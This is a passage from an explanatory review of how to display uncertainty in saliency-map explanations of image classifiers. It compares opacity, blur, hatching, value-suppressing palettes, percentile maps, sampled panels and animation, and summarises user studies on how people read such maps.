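Many tools already lay a translucent heatmap over the photograph, so it takes little work to make the colour fainter where the score is uncertain. With an opacity of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the screen shows

$$\alpha \times \text{colour} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{background}$$

Suppose the scale runs from white at 0 to red at 1, and the background is white. A pixel with mean importance $\mu$ and opacity $\alpha$ then appears as a red of strength $\alpha\mu$. If its importance is 0.2 and known exactly, the opacity is 1 and the strength is 0.2. If its mean importance is 0.8 but very uncertain, the opacity might be 0.25, and the strength is again $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. The two pixels are the same pink, so readers cannot tell them apart, even with a legend.

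A colour scale that doesn't end at the background colour avoids this. If the scale runs from blue at 0 to red at 1, the first pixel is a solid bluish purple and the second is a pale pinkish purple. The blue–white–red scales that are common for signed scores have a similar problem, because they show both a score of exactly zero and an unknown score as white.

When a heatmap is laid over a photograph, the displayed colour also depends on the photograph beneath, so the same uncertain score looks different on brown fur and on green grass. Participants in MacEachren and colleagues' study accepted transparency as a sign of uncertainty only when "more obscured" meant less certain. But fading a heatmap makes the photograph clearest where the explanation is least certain, which might draw the eye to the wrong place. A grey fog over uncertain regions would match the participants' ratings better, but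 it would hide those parts of the photograph.

### Blur, sketchy edges and hatching

Blur is among the most intuitive signs of uncertainty, but people can't measure it well. *Evaluating Sketchy Lines for the Visualization of Qualitative Uncertainty* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Kosara and colleagues. Participants could tell levels of blur apart, but they could not say how large the difference was or find objects with the same level, and they disliked looking at blurred objects. Blur may also make a display less credible. In a study described in ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust, but new research shows it makes people* (2026), people rated maps with softened or blurred points as less trustworthy.

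On a heatmap, blur also mixes neighbouring scores. If a doubtful score of 0.9 is surrounded by zeros, averaging over three-by-three-pixel squares makes it look like a reliable 0.1. A fuzzy outline around a map symbol doesn't have this effect as long as the symbol keeps its colour. Readers of a Grad-CAM map might also confuse deliberate blur with the map's usual soft edges.

Boukhelifa and colleagues tested sketchy lines, which look drawn by a shaky hand and stray further from their path as uncertainty grows. People found them as intuitive as blur, but preferred dashed lines to both. According to *Perception of Line Attributes for Visualization*, people can distinguish considerably more levels of line width than of waviness, dashing or lightness, so a sketchy line can probably show only a few levels of uncertainty.

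A heatmap has no lines unless someone draws a contour around the pixels above a threshold. A sketchy contour could show that the edge of this region moves from one training run to the next. But it could also suggest to readers that the region has a real edge whose position is uncertain, when the edge comes from a threshold the developer chose.

Hatching is better supported by evidence than most colour-based signs of uncertainty. *A Data- and Task- Oriented Design Framework for Bivariate Communication of Uncertainty* (2021) reviews ranking tasks in which Retchless and Brewer compared patterns with colour changes for showing uncertainty on coloured maps. All the colour changes did significantly worse than the patterns, and no pattern was clearly the best. Colour changes worked better when they varied lightness and divided uncertainty into a few classes.

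The advantage of patterns makes sense because a reader can still see the original colour between the lines. But hatching with lines four pixels apart can't show uncertainty that changes from pixel to pixel. It would suit a map that scores whole segments, or a Grad-CAM map of 14 by 14 cells, where each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide.

### Two-dimensional colour scales

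A two-dimensional colour scale gives every combination of score and uncertainty its own colour, for example by using hue for the score and saturation for the uncertainty. Eight levels of score and four of uncertainty require 32 colours, many of which look alike.

In *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes* (2018), Correll, Moritz and Heer proposed using fewer colours where the data are less certain. Such a palette might have 15 colours in total, with eight at the lowest level of uncertainty, four at the next, then two, and a single grey at the highest. Scores of 0.55 and 0.70 would have different colours at the lowest level and the same colour at the next. The legend is shaped like a fan. Its outer ring distinguishes the most values, and the distinctions become coarser towards the centre (*Reframing Spatial Uncertainty Visualisation with a Layered Grammar of Graphics*, 2026).

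In a crowdsourced experiment, Correll and colleagues found that people gave uncertainty more weight in their decisions with these palettes than with ordinary two-dimensional ones. This is promising for saliency maps, where readers may take small differences between unreliable scores too seriously. However, the palettes merge scores crudely. In the example, uncertain scores of 0.51 and 0.74 share a colour at the second level, while 0.49 and 0.51 differ in colour at every level except the highest.

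Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, tested whether colour scales of this kind hide patterns that could easily be due to chance. They adapted the Ishihara test for colour blindness, and 137 people looked for a digit among about 1,000 coloured circles. The digit's circles differed from the background in average value by 0 to 4 units, and each circle's value had a standard deviation of 1 to 5 units. Ideally, as the standard deviation grows, the digit should become harder to see at about the rate at which a statistical test stops detecting it.

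Two of the five designs showed 50 random draws from each circle's distribution instead of its mean and standard deviation. One divided the circle into a mosaic of small tiles, one per draw. The other laid the draws on top of each other, each with an opacity of 1/50, so they blended into one colour. The table uses Mason and colleagues' coefficients to give the factor by which each extra unit of standard deviation multiplied the odds of naming the right digit.

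| Design | Change in odds per unit |
|---|---|
| Mean only | × 1.20 (not significant) |
| Hue for mean, saturation for uncertainty | × 0.96 (not significant) |
| Value-suppressing palette | × 0.08 |
| Mosaic of draws | × 0.50 |
| Blended draws | × 0.55 |

Saturation hid doubtful digits no more than leaving uncertainty out did. The value-suppressing palette had a large average effect, but mostly because the picture was a single colour at the highest standard deviation. At that level it also hid digits that a statistical test would have detected. The mosaic and the blend matched the test results more closely, though they hid the digit too much when uncertainty was low and too little when it was high. Blending also produces many colours that don't appear in any legend.

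The result for saturation is weaker evidence against using it in heatmaps than it seems. All the circles in a picture had the same standard deviation, so saturation never distinguished a certain region from an uncertain one, and participants had no legend. The experiment showed that duller colours don't stop people from seeing a pattern, but it didn't test whether people would notice which part of a heatmap is duller, or understand why if a legend explained it.

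The scale chosen for uncertainty strongly affects which patterns are visible with a value-suppressing palette. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) maps the same data twice with such a palette. A spatial trend is visible in the first map but almost invisible in the second, only because the second map's uncertainty scale covers just the range of that dataset. A saliency tool that stretched every map's uncertainty from 0 to 1 would have the same fault, turning the least stable pixels grey even if their scores had hardly varied.

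Other work with these palettes is less directly relevant. *Taken By Surprise?* (Ndlovu, Shrestha and Harrison, 2023) found clear differences between what 300 people took from plain maps, maps of "surprise" and maps with a value-suppressing palette. But the palette suppressed rates according to surprise, roughly how far a rate is from what one would expect, rather than how precisely the rate was known.

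Mason and colleagues also point out that a value-suppressing palette can't represent a value that jumps between two distant outcomes. If a dog's ear scores 0 in half of the networks and 1 in the rest, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the ear turns grey. A mosaic would show half of its tiles dark and half bright. A Grad-CAM cell of 16 by 16 pixels has room for 16 tiles of four by four pixels, one for each of 16 networks, but a map that scores single pixels has no room for tiles. Even where the tiles fit, a reader could hardly see that one ear is bright in exactly the networks where the other is dark.

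### Dividing the standard deviation by the mean

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro chose to merge the two numbers. Their map shows the coefficient of variation at each pixel:

$$\mathrm{CV}_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}$$

A standard deviation of 0.1 is small for a score of 0.8 and large for a score of 0.05, and the ratio of standard deviation to mean takes this into account. The ratio also stays the same if all the scores are doubled. (This would not be true of the paper's formula as written, which omits the square root from the standard deviation.) The ratio causes problems when the mean is close to zero, as three example pixels show.

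| Pixel | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's nose | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Dog's ear | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Grass | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |

The grass is the brightest of the three, even though its score is near zero in nearly every network and its importance is not in dispute. If one more training run moved its mean from 0.01 to −0.01, the coefficient would jump from 2 to about −2, and at a mean of exactly zero it is undefined. Taking absolute values prevents the sign change, but the coefficient is still inflated. Many pixels in a gradient or integrated-gradients map have small scores of either sign, so the brightest parts of a coefficient-of-variation map may be the least interesting.

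A low coefficient doesn't identify the important pixels either. A pixel with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has the same coefficient as the dog's nose, but only an eighth of its importance. The reader also needs the mean map. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro print it beside the coefficient map, along with a map of the standard deviation.

They tried the method on small photographs in ten classes and on faces labelled with expressions. They sampled networks in four ways, including ensembles and dropout, and explained each network with guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave cleaner maps with lower standard deviations in their examples of a truck and a surprised face, and they concluded that its explanations have high confidence. But guided backpropagation is largely insensitive to a network's weights, so its maps would agree across networks even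 if the maps were unfaithful.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also deleted pixels from photographs, once in order of mean score and once in order of standard deviation. For trucks, with an ensemble and guided backpropagation, the class score during deletion averaged 0.62 using the mean and 0.59 using the standard deviation, where lower is better. The standard deviation therefore identified influential pixels about as well as the mean did. This suggests that scores vary most where they are large, so a plain map of the standard deviation could look much like the importance map. That is a good reason to divide by the mean, at least where the mean is not close to zero. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro did not run the deletion test on the merged map, and they left testing it on readers to future work.

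### Unimportant, unknown or undefined

When pale colours can indicate uncertainty as well as low importance, a pale region has at least three possible meanings. Suppose a hospital finds that the watermark in the corner of an X-ray is pale in the visual explanation.

| Meaning | Example | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant | The score is near zero in every run | Look for other problems |
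| Unknown | The score exists, but its estimates vary widely | Collect more samples or test the watermark directly |
| Undefined | The method or the question gives no single score | Change the method or ask a narrower question |

A score can be mathematically undefined, such as the coefficient of variation when the mean is zero or the gradient of the fire alarm when both detectors give the same signal. Software often replaces undefined scores with zero, and the colour scale then shows them as unimportant.

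A pale uncertainty map can even mean that the prediction is highly uncertain. In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) make "uncertainty maps" for systems that detect faked videos. Each pixel shows the gradient of the prediction's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. With two classes, real and fake, the entropy peaks when both have a probability of 50%. The gradient is zero at that peak, so before any rescaling the map is blank exactly when the prediction is most uncertain. The maps concern uncertainty in the prediction, so even a bright one would not show how much an explanation varies.

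A display can separate the three meanings by giving each its own mark. It could use pale colour only for low scores, hatching for unreliable ones and a cross for regions without an answer. The legend would need to be specific, for example "pale: below 0.1 in all 30 networks; hatched: range above 0.5 across the 30 networks; crossed: no single score". If it said only "uncertain", a reader wouldn't know whether the developer had varied the network, the explanation method or both.

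Marking missing values in a visualisation seems better than leaving them blank. In a study by Song and Szafir, summarised in lecture slides from the University of Washington (2022), highlighting missing values raised the perceived quality of the data, whereas leaving them out lowered its perceived quality and credibility. But people gave the highest ratings when the gaps were filled by interpolation. A smooth heatmap with invented scores would probably be rated well too, so good ratings can't be the only aim.

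The mark could be a small picture, such as a question mark. MacEachren and colleagues found that people rated pictorial symbols slightly more intuitive than abstract ones (5.13 against 4.98 on average) but took longer to compare map regions filled with them (3.8 seconds against 3.1). The delay would matter little for a mark that appears in only a few places.

Indeterminacy needs its own mark because the usual signs of uncertainty come from the study of measurement error. MacEachren and colleagues tested three kinds of uncertainty: accuracy, precision and the trustworthiness of a source. In each case there is a true value that someone might know better. A reader who understands fading this way will expect a faded region to become clear with more data.

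Readers can't correct that expectation from the numbers behind the display. For the damaged barley grain, one map might give the bare area a score of 1 and its border 0, while another gives the reverse. Perhaps one map is right and nobody knows which, or perhaps the network responds to the contrast between the two areas and both maps are acceptable. Either way, the mean and standard deviation are 0.5 in both areas, so any opacity, blur or palette calculated from them will look the same in both cases.

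In the second case, the 0.5 depends on which methods the developer averages. If the developer adds two more that favour the border, the border's mean rises to 0.75 and that of the bare area falls to 0.25, though nothing about the network or the grain has changed. The developer has to recognise the indeterminacy by thinking about the question, and then state it in words, for example "this map does not settle whether the bare grain or its border deserves the credit". A cross with that legend would stop readers from waiting for a better estimate, but they still wouldn't see the two maps it replaced.

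## Uncertainty across several images: panels, percentiles and animation

Unlike a single image, several images can show how scores vary together. A developer might print the maps of a few retrained networks, put a map of the average beside a map of the spread, or play many maps as an animation. These arrangements can look alike on the page, but readers need to interpret them differently because the images may be alternatives, parts of one answer, or answers to different questions.

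### Two patches and three ensembles

Three hypothetical ensembles of networks score two patches of a photograph, left and right. In ensemble A, half of the networks use only the left patch and score the patches (1, 0), while the other half use only the right and score them (0, 1). In ensemble B, each patch independently scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a quarter of the networks use both patches and another quarter use neither, relying on the rest of the photograph. In ensemble C, every network gives (0.5, 0.5).

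In A and B, half of the scores at each patch are 0 and half are 1, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(0-0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5)^2} = 0.5$$

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B | Ensemble C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of individual networks | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Mean | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Standard deviation | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

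All three ensembles have the same mean map. A second panel showing the standard deviation distinguishes C, but A and B still look identical. They differ only in the correlation between the two patches' scores, which is −1 in A and 0 in B. A developer could print the correlation for two patches, but a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid has 19,110 pairs of cells, too many to list.

A panel of maps from randomly chosen networks shows the difference. Every map from A has exactly one bright patch, while only half of the maps from B do. The chance that eight maps from B all have exactly one bright patch is 1 in 256. For three maps the chance is 1 in 8, so a panel of three is weak evidence that each network uses only one of the two patches.

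### Percentile maps

Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, proposed showing a row of maps that runs from cautious to generous. They start from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network. In its basic form, each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

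If a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 3 and −1, it passes back 9 and −3. The resulting heatmap shows positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue.

Bykov and colleagues' Bayesian version of LRP samples many networks and makes an LRP map for each. At every pixel, it sorts the scores and takes the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, which become five maps. For photographs, they drew 100 samples by leaving dropout on in one trained network. The 5th percentile at a pixel therefore depends on only about five of the 100 maps, and they note that more extreme percentiles would need more samples.

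In one photograph that the network classified as a castle, the standard LRP map gave positive relevance to a lamppost and a car as well as the castle. In the 5th percentile map, the lamppost was blue (negative relevance) and the castle was still red (positive). The lamppost turned red towards the 95th percentile, so it counted for "castle" in some sampled networks and against it in others. A reader who saw only the 5th percentile map might wrongly conclude that the lamppost counted against "castle".

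A pixel that is red in the 5th percentile map has a positive score in about 95% of the sampled maps. This holds for each pixel separately. If 20 regions each had a positive score in 95% of the sampled maps, independently of one another, all 20 would be positive in only 36% of the maps.

In ensemble A, the 5th percentile is 0 and the 95th is 1 at both patches, so the percentile maps are (0, 0) and (1, 1). No network in the ensemble has either map. A reader might correctly conclude from the first map that the networks agree on neither patch, but would miss that every network uses one of them. Ensemble B has the same percentile maps, so this display can't distinguish it from A either.

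Bykov and colleagues also scaled each map separately, so full red can stand for a much lower score in the 5th percentile map than in the 95th. A single scale for the whole row would avoid this, but the low-percentile maps might then be very faint.

Bykov and colleagues tested the maps on 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 photographs. They replaced pixels with random values, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recorded how fast the class score fell. The class score fell faster with the 5th percentile map than with standard LRP, especially over roughly the first 12% of pixels. The 50th percentile map behaved much like standard LRP on the digits. This is good evidence that consistently high scores identify influential pixels. The experiment did not test whether the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile has the right width, or whether readers understand the row.

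They also trained a network on photographs of horses, some of which had a watermark in the corner. In one example, the watermark remained red even at the 5th percentile. A result like this would help the hospital auditing its X-ray classifier, because all the dropout samples are variants of the one installed network. Covering the watermark would still test its effect more directly.

Bykov, Höhne and colleagues later called the 5th percentile map the "intersection" and the 95th the "union" in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021). They tested both with 100 separately trained networks on digits pasted over random photographs. The first column of numbers gives the probability that a random pixel on the digit scores higher than one in the background. The second gives the share of positive relevance that lies on the digit.

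| Map | Digit pixel scores higher | Positive relevance on the digit |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.16 | 100% |
| Average | 0.50 | 94% |
| 95th percentile | 0.88 | 77% |

The few pixels that stay positive at the 5th percentile are almost certain to lie on the digit. But most digit pixels score lower than the background in that map and higher in the 95th percentile map, which suggests that scores vary more between networks on the digit than on the background. The "union" may therefore be bright on the digit partly because scores vary there, rather than because the networks agree that those pixels matter.

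For images of lung tissue, the 99th percentile map matched pathologists' markings of cancer cells best, scoring 0.72 on the first measure, against 0.66 for the average and 0.60 for the 1st percentile. The researchers suggest high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour could do serious harm, and low ones for finding the most certain regions. That seems sensible for finding tumours, but as a test of how well the maps explain the network, agreement with pathologists mainly measures plausibility.

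### Alternatives and representatives

The table compares common arrangements and shows what each would look like for ensemble A.

| Arrangement | How to read the images | Ensemble A |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | As parts of one summary | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) |
| Row of percentiles | As limits for each pixel separately | From (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
| Random sample of maps | As alternatives, each from an actual network | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and so on |
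| Average of each cluster, with its share | As groups of alternatives | (1, 0) for 50% and (0, 1) for 50% |
| One map per method | As answers to different questions about one network | (1, 0) each time, if this network uses only the left patch |
| Animation | As alternatives shown in turn | One bright patch that jumps from side to side |

The first two arrangements summarise what Chen and colleagues call the explanation distribution, while a random sample shows individual maps from it. A sample also avoids averaging two maps into a third that no network produced. But readers have to compare the panels to find what they share, which is hard with thirty panels.

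Clustering reduces the number of panels. Bykov and colleagues (2021) grouped the gradient maps for a picture of trousers into seven clusters and showed the average of each. They treat a cluster's share of the samples as the strength of the strategy it represents. A share of 40% means that 40% of the sampled networks gave maps of that kind, but readers could easily misread it as 40% of the reason for one network's prediction.

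The averages can mislead if there are too few clusters. Ensemble B needs four clusters, each with a share of 25%. If a developer asked for two, the algorithm might separate the networks by their left patch and give averages of (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), which match no network's map. Printing the actual map closest to each average would avoid this, though it would still hide the variation within a cluster.

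### Panels that are all true at once

Several panels can also describe a single network, with no uncertainty about any of them. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for small regions of an image that are enough by themselves for a classifier to recognise it. They divided each photograph into 49 patches, blanked out or blurred most of them, and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. About 80% of photographs had such a set with ten patches or fewer.

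In Shitole and colleagues' widest search, 18% of images had two to four sets of patches with no patch in common, and 31% had two to five if two sets could share a patch. They also report averages of about two and five sets per image, but these are hard to reconcile with the percentages, since 79% and 59% of images had only one set.

Suppose that a bird's head and its wing are each sufficient for the network's classification. Two panels, one showing the head and the other the wing, are then both correct explanations. A reader who takes them for competing hypotheses would wrongly expect more research to eliminate one. Separate panels are also a practical way to show this "or" relationship, which is hard to show in a single heatmap.

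Shitole and colleagues warn that showing many maps can overwhelm people and hide what the maps have in common. Their structured attention graph instead puts a few varied sufficient regions at the top. Below each region are copies with a patch removed, each labelled with the network's remaining confidence.

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a test of the graphs on 100 people, who saw two partly covered versions of a photograph and had to choose the one that the network would classify more confidently. The graphs raised accuracy from an average of 57% to 86%. Accuracy was slightly lower with single heatmaps than with no explanation, but the difference was not significant.

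This is a large improvement, but the number of panels may not be the main reason. The graphs show how the network's confidence changes when patches are removed, which is close to what participants were asked. Shitole and colleagues report that people understood better how important patches were with the full graph than with only the sufficient regions at the top. Several plain heatmaps might therefore help much less.

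Panels made by different methods need another kind of caption. For the fire alarm with two detectors, a map of the effect of removing each detector is (0, 0), and a map of the effect of each detector alone is (1, 1). These are also the 5th and 95th percentile maps of ensemble A. The alarm's maps show two exact facts about one device, whereas the ensemble's maps show the limits of variation between networks. Because the pictures are identical, the captions have to state the difference, for example "effect of removing each detector" and "effect of each detector alone". Averaging the alarm's two maps would give (0.5, 0.5), which describes neither effect.

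### Animation

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) notes that a developer can use the same idea for an ensemble by giving each model's predictions a frame. For ensemble A, the bright patch would jump between left and right and never appear on both sides in the same frame. For B, some frames would have two bright patches and some none.

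*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) tested such animations on 288 people. Participants saw plots of the amounts of two chemicals, A and B, in vials of seawater, and estimated how often a vial had more B than A. One group saw a new vial every 0.4 seconds. The others saw either error bars or violin plots, which are wider where values are more common. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

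| Relationship between the chemicals | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plots | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, means 5 apart | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| Independent, means 10 apart | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| Strongly correlated, means 5 apart | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |

The first and last rows parallel ensembles B and A. The two pairs of chemicals had the same spread and the same difference in means, and only the correlation made the correct answers so different. Static plots of each chemical can't show that correlation. However, someone who assumed independence would have answered 59% in the last row and been wrong by only 26 percentage points. Most people did much worse, so the static plots must have confused them in other ways too.

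Viewers estimated the average level of one widely varying chemical less accurately from animation than from error bars, which marked the average with a line. Their error was 9.6 parts per million with animation and 2.1 with error bars. A mean map has the same advantage over a sequence of saliency maps, because it shows the average directly.

*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) used a more realistic task. Participants saw a year of job figures and judged whether they came from a growing or a flat job market, using displays of how much the figures could vary in each market. With animated bars, 50 people could make this judgement from evidence about five times weaker than they needed with error bars.

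A second experiment compared animated lines with a static plot of the same kind of lines overlaid. At 0.4 seconds per frame, people using the animation could manage with evidence about 17 times weaker than they needed with the static plot, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 150. Much of the difference came from a few people who did very badly, mostly with the static plot. At 0.1 seconds per frame, the advantage was smaller and no longer reliable.

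These results are encouraging for saliency maps, but the experiments involved two or three quantities, or one line, rather than thousands of pixels. They compared animation with static summaries or overlaid lines, not separate panels, so they don't show whether animation is better than a printed sample. The closest evidence on maps is older. Hullman and colleagues report that Evans compared land-cover maps, including one that flickered between all the data and only the highly certain data. People generally found the flickering helpful, though some found it annoying.

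An animation also shows only a sample. If 3% of networks rely on a watermark, a viewer who watches 25 random frames has a 47% chance of never seeing it. Participants in Hullman and colleagues' study watched a median of 89 frames per screen. Watching that many would reduce the chance to 7% but take about 36 seconds.

For a single quantity, a designer can avoid some of this by choosing representative frames. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) used 20 quantiles, which are values spaced evenly by probability from low to high. Whole maps can't be ordered this way, because one map can be brighter on the left and another on the right. Sorting each pixel separately would produce the percentile maps again, and those may not match any single network's map.

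### The first picture of a black hole

Astronomers faced a similar choice of images when they made the first picture of a black hole. Their radio telescopes had measured only some of the information needed to image the centre of the galaxy M87, so many images could fit the data. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) describes how the researchers dealt with this.

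Four teams first made images without discussing their work with each other for seven weeks. All four found a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly a hundred-millionth of a degree, that was brighter in the south. The ring's thickness and the pattern of brightness around it varied substantially between images.

The researchers then tried 49,308 combinations of settings across three software pipelines. An acceptable combination had to fit the telescope data and do well on simulated data from four known shapes: a ring, a crescent, a disk and a pair of blobs. This left 30 combinations for one pipeline, 529 for another and 1,572 for the third. In a further check, they left the disk out when choosing the settings, and all three pipelines still reconstructed it as a disk. This is good evidence that the software did not simply turn everything into a ring.

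For each of the four nights, the researchers took three images, one per pipeline, blurred them to about the same resolution, and averaged them to make the final picture. As Sartori argues, trust in the picture depends on how it was made. The familiar orange ring does not show this process, but the paper also includes the individual images.

The paper also shows the mean of the largest acceptable set beside maps of its standard deviation and of the standard deviation divided by the mean. The ring was better supported than the details of its brightness. The images varied most at three bright "knots" in the lower half of the ring, and the researchers could not determine whether the knots were real. When they removed the data from the Large Millimeter Telescope in Mexico, the ring remained but its bright side moved to the opposite side.

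The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration warns that its acceptable images are not a sample from a probability distribution. If 60% of them contained a knot, that would not make the knot 60% likely, because the percentage depends on which settings the researchers tried. The same applies to saliency maps made with different baselines or smoothing settings.

Averaging made more sense for the black hole than it would for ensemble A. The gas around the black hole had a definite brightness, so the images were all estimates of the same thing, and they agreed on its main feature. If half of them had shown a knot on the left and half on the right, the average would have shown two faint knots, even though no single image showed both.

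Saliency researchers could adapt the test on known shapes by training networks to rely on a planted watermark and rejecting methods that fail to highlight it. This would expose some bad methods, but it could not determine how to divide credit between two features when either alone would produce the same output, as with two smoke detectors.

### Choosing the panels

A developer with maps from thirty networks and room for only four can make the explanation look stable or unreliable by choosing which maps to print, even though every map is genuine. Suppose 27 of the networks score a dog's head above the grass and three do the opposite. The developer could print four of the 27 and hide the disagreement, or print the three exceptions and one other, which would make a minority of 10% look like a majority of 75%.

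Random selection prevents this but can still mislead. Four maps drawn at random from the thirty would miss all three exceptions 64% of the time. Choosing maps for their variety makes a rare strategy more likely to appear but exaggerates how common it is. Diverse feature visualisations have a similar problem, because the procedure rewards differences between the images.

The developer can label a panel of exceptions with its cluster's share, such as "3 of 30 networks". A random panel needs a caption such as "four networks drawn at random from thirty". In either case, the developer should fix the selection rule before looking at the maps, because it is easy to find a reason to drop an ugly one afterwards.

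## How readers interpret maps and displayed uncertainty

Researchers have often tested how well people understand a model after seeing a single saliency map, but have rarely tested whether people expect another training run to produce the same map. Experiments on displayed uncertainty have mostly used bar charts and geographical maps.

### Captions and photographs

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ran an early test in which they knew roughly what each network relied on. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a one-word caption at the bottom. The caption always matched the picture for one network and was random for another. They then tested each network on photographs without captions, where its accuracy would stay high only if it relied on the picture.

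Fifty online workers tried to judge from saliency maps whether a picture or its caption mattered more to a neural network. Each worker saw maps of one network, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and rated the importance of the picture and the caption from 1 to 10. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 300 judgements, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, if the judgements were independent. The workers were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

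The experiment doesn't separate errors in the maps from errors in reading them. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so the maps must be part of the problem. But the workers also had to turn thousands of pixel scores into two ratings, with no rule for combining them. Suppose a caption has 100 pixels scored 0.9 and a cab has 2,000 pixels scored 0.1. The caption is much brighter, but the cab has the larger total, 200 against 90. Whether the map or the reading was at fault, someone with only one map would have had no sign that it was misleading.

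### Predicting a network's answers

Researchers can also test whether people understand a network by asking them to predict its output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed 64 people with technical backgrounds 14 photographs and asked whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each. For every photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples along with the network's answers. Half also saw saliency maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, for the examples but not for the photograph itself.

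People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one photograph out of 14, and the maps accounted for about 6% of the variation between participants. They made no difference to people's confidence.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to, and for people with maps, 84% of these were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs. Without maps, the share was 55%, and the rest were general properties such as background, colour and image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may lead people to neglect properties such as contrast, which can affect a network but have no specific location in the image. That seems plausible, though a larger share of features like ears and legs doesn't prove that people thought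 less about contrast.

Participants also overestimated the network's accuracy, expecting it to be right on 67% of the photographs when it was right on 43%. They correctly predicted 79% of its correct detections, but 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. (The paper's conclusion gives 49% and 44% for the last two, perhaps counting only people who saw maps.) Maps are especially unhelpful for misses because they can highlight evidence for a horse, but not the missing feature that would have led the network to recognise one.

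*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of map in an experiment with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw one kind of map for 12 classes of photograph. For each class, they estimated how often the network was right and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

| Method | Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | Wrong predictions | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Trust in the maps (1 to 5) |
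|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 | 37% | 3.98 | 3.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 | 39% | 3.91 | 3.34 |
| LIME | 21.3 | 40% | 3.87 | 3.41 |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than both other methods for estimating accuracy, and better than LIME for predicting individual answers. These advantages are small, and the study had no group without maps. The study's network, ResNet-50, classifies roughly three quarters of such photographs correctly. If the test photographs were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

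Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. People were about as satisfied with guided backpropagation as with Grad-CAM, even though guided backpropagation is insensitive to a network's weights. Satisfaction therefore seems to be a poor test of faithfulness. Guided backpropagation also scored best on four of the study's seven mathematical metrics, so those four would not have identified the most useful map either.

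Kares and colleagues found that, for Grad-CAM and LIME, people estimated the network's accuracy better for classes whose maps were less stable, meaning that they changed more when the researchers slightly disturbed the input. The researchers had expected the opposite. The study used only 12 classes, so the network's accuracy may simply have been easier to guess for some of them.

These modest results are typical. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found no effect more often than a benefit, while some maps made performance worse. Maps also led people to assume that the AI was correct, even when its predictions were wrong or uncertain. Outcomes varied a lot with the task, images and people, so a small average effect could hide real benefits in some settings.

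### One map in three displays

How people read a map also depends on how it is drawn. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps captured the object in a photograph. One group saw binary masks, which show only the regions above a threshold. Another saw contours at five levels, and the third saw ordinary heatmaps.

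In early trials, Zhao and colleagues showed one picture at a time, but the answers varied a lot and depended strongly on the order of the pictures. They therefore showed nine versions of each map at once and let participants choose as many as they thought captured the object. The versions differed in the threshold of the mask, the lowest contour, or the scores at which the heatmap's colours began and ended. Each participant judged 60 maps. A third spread well beyond the object, a third covered only a small part of it, and a third partially overlapped it.

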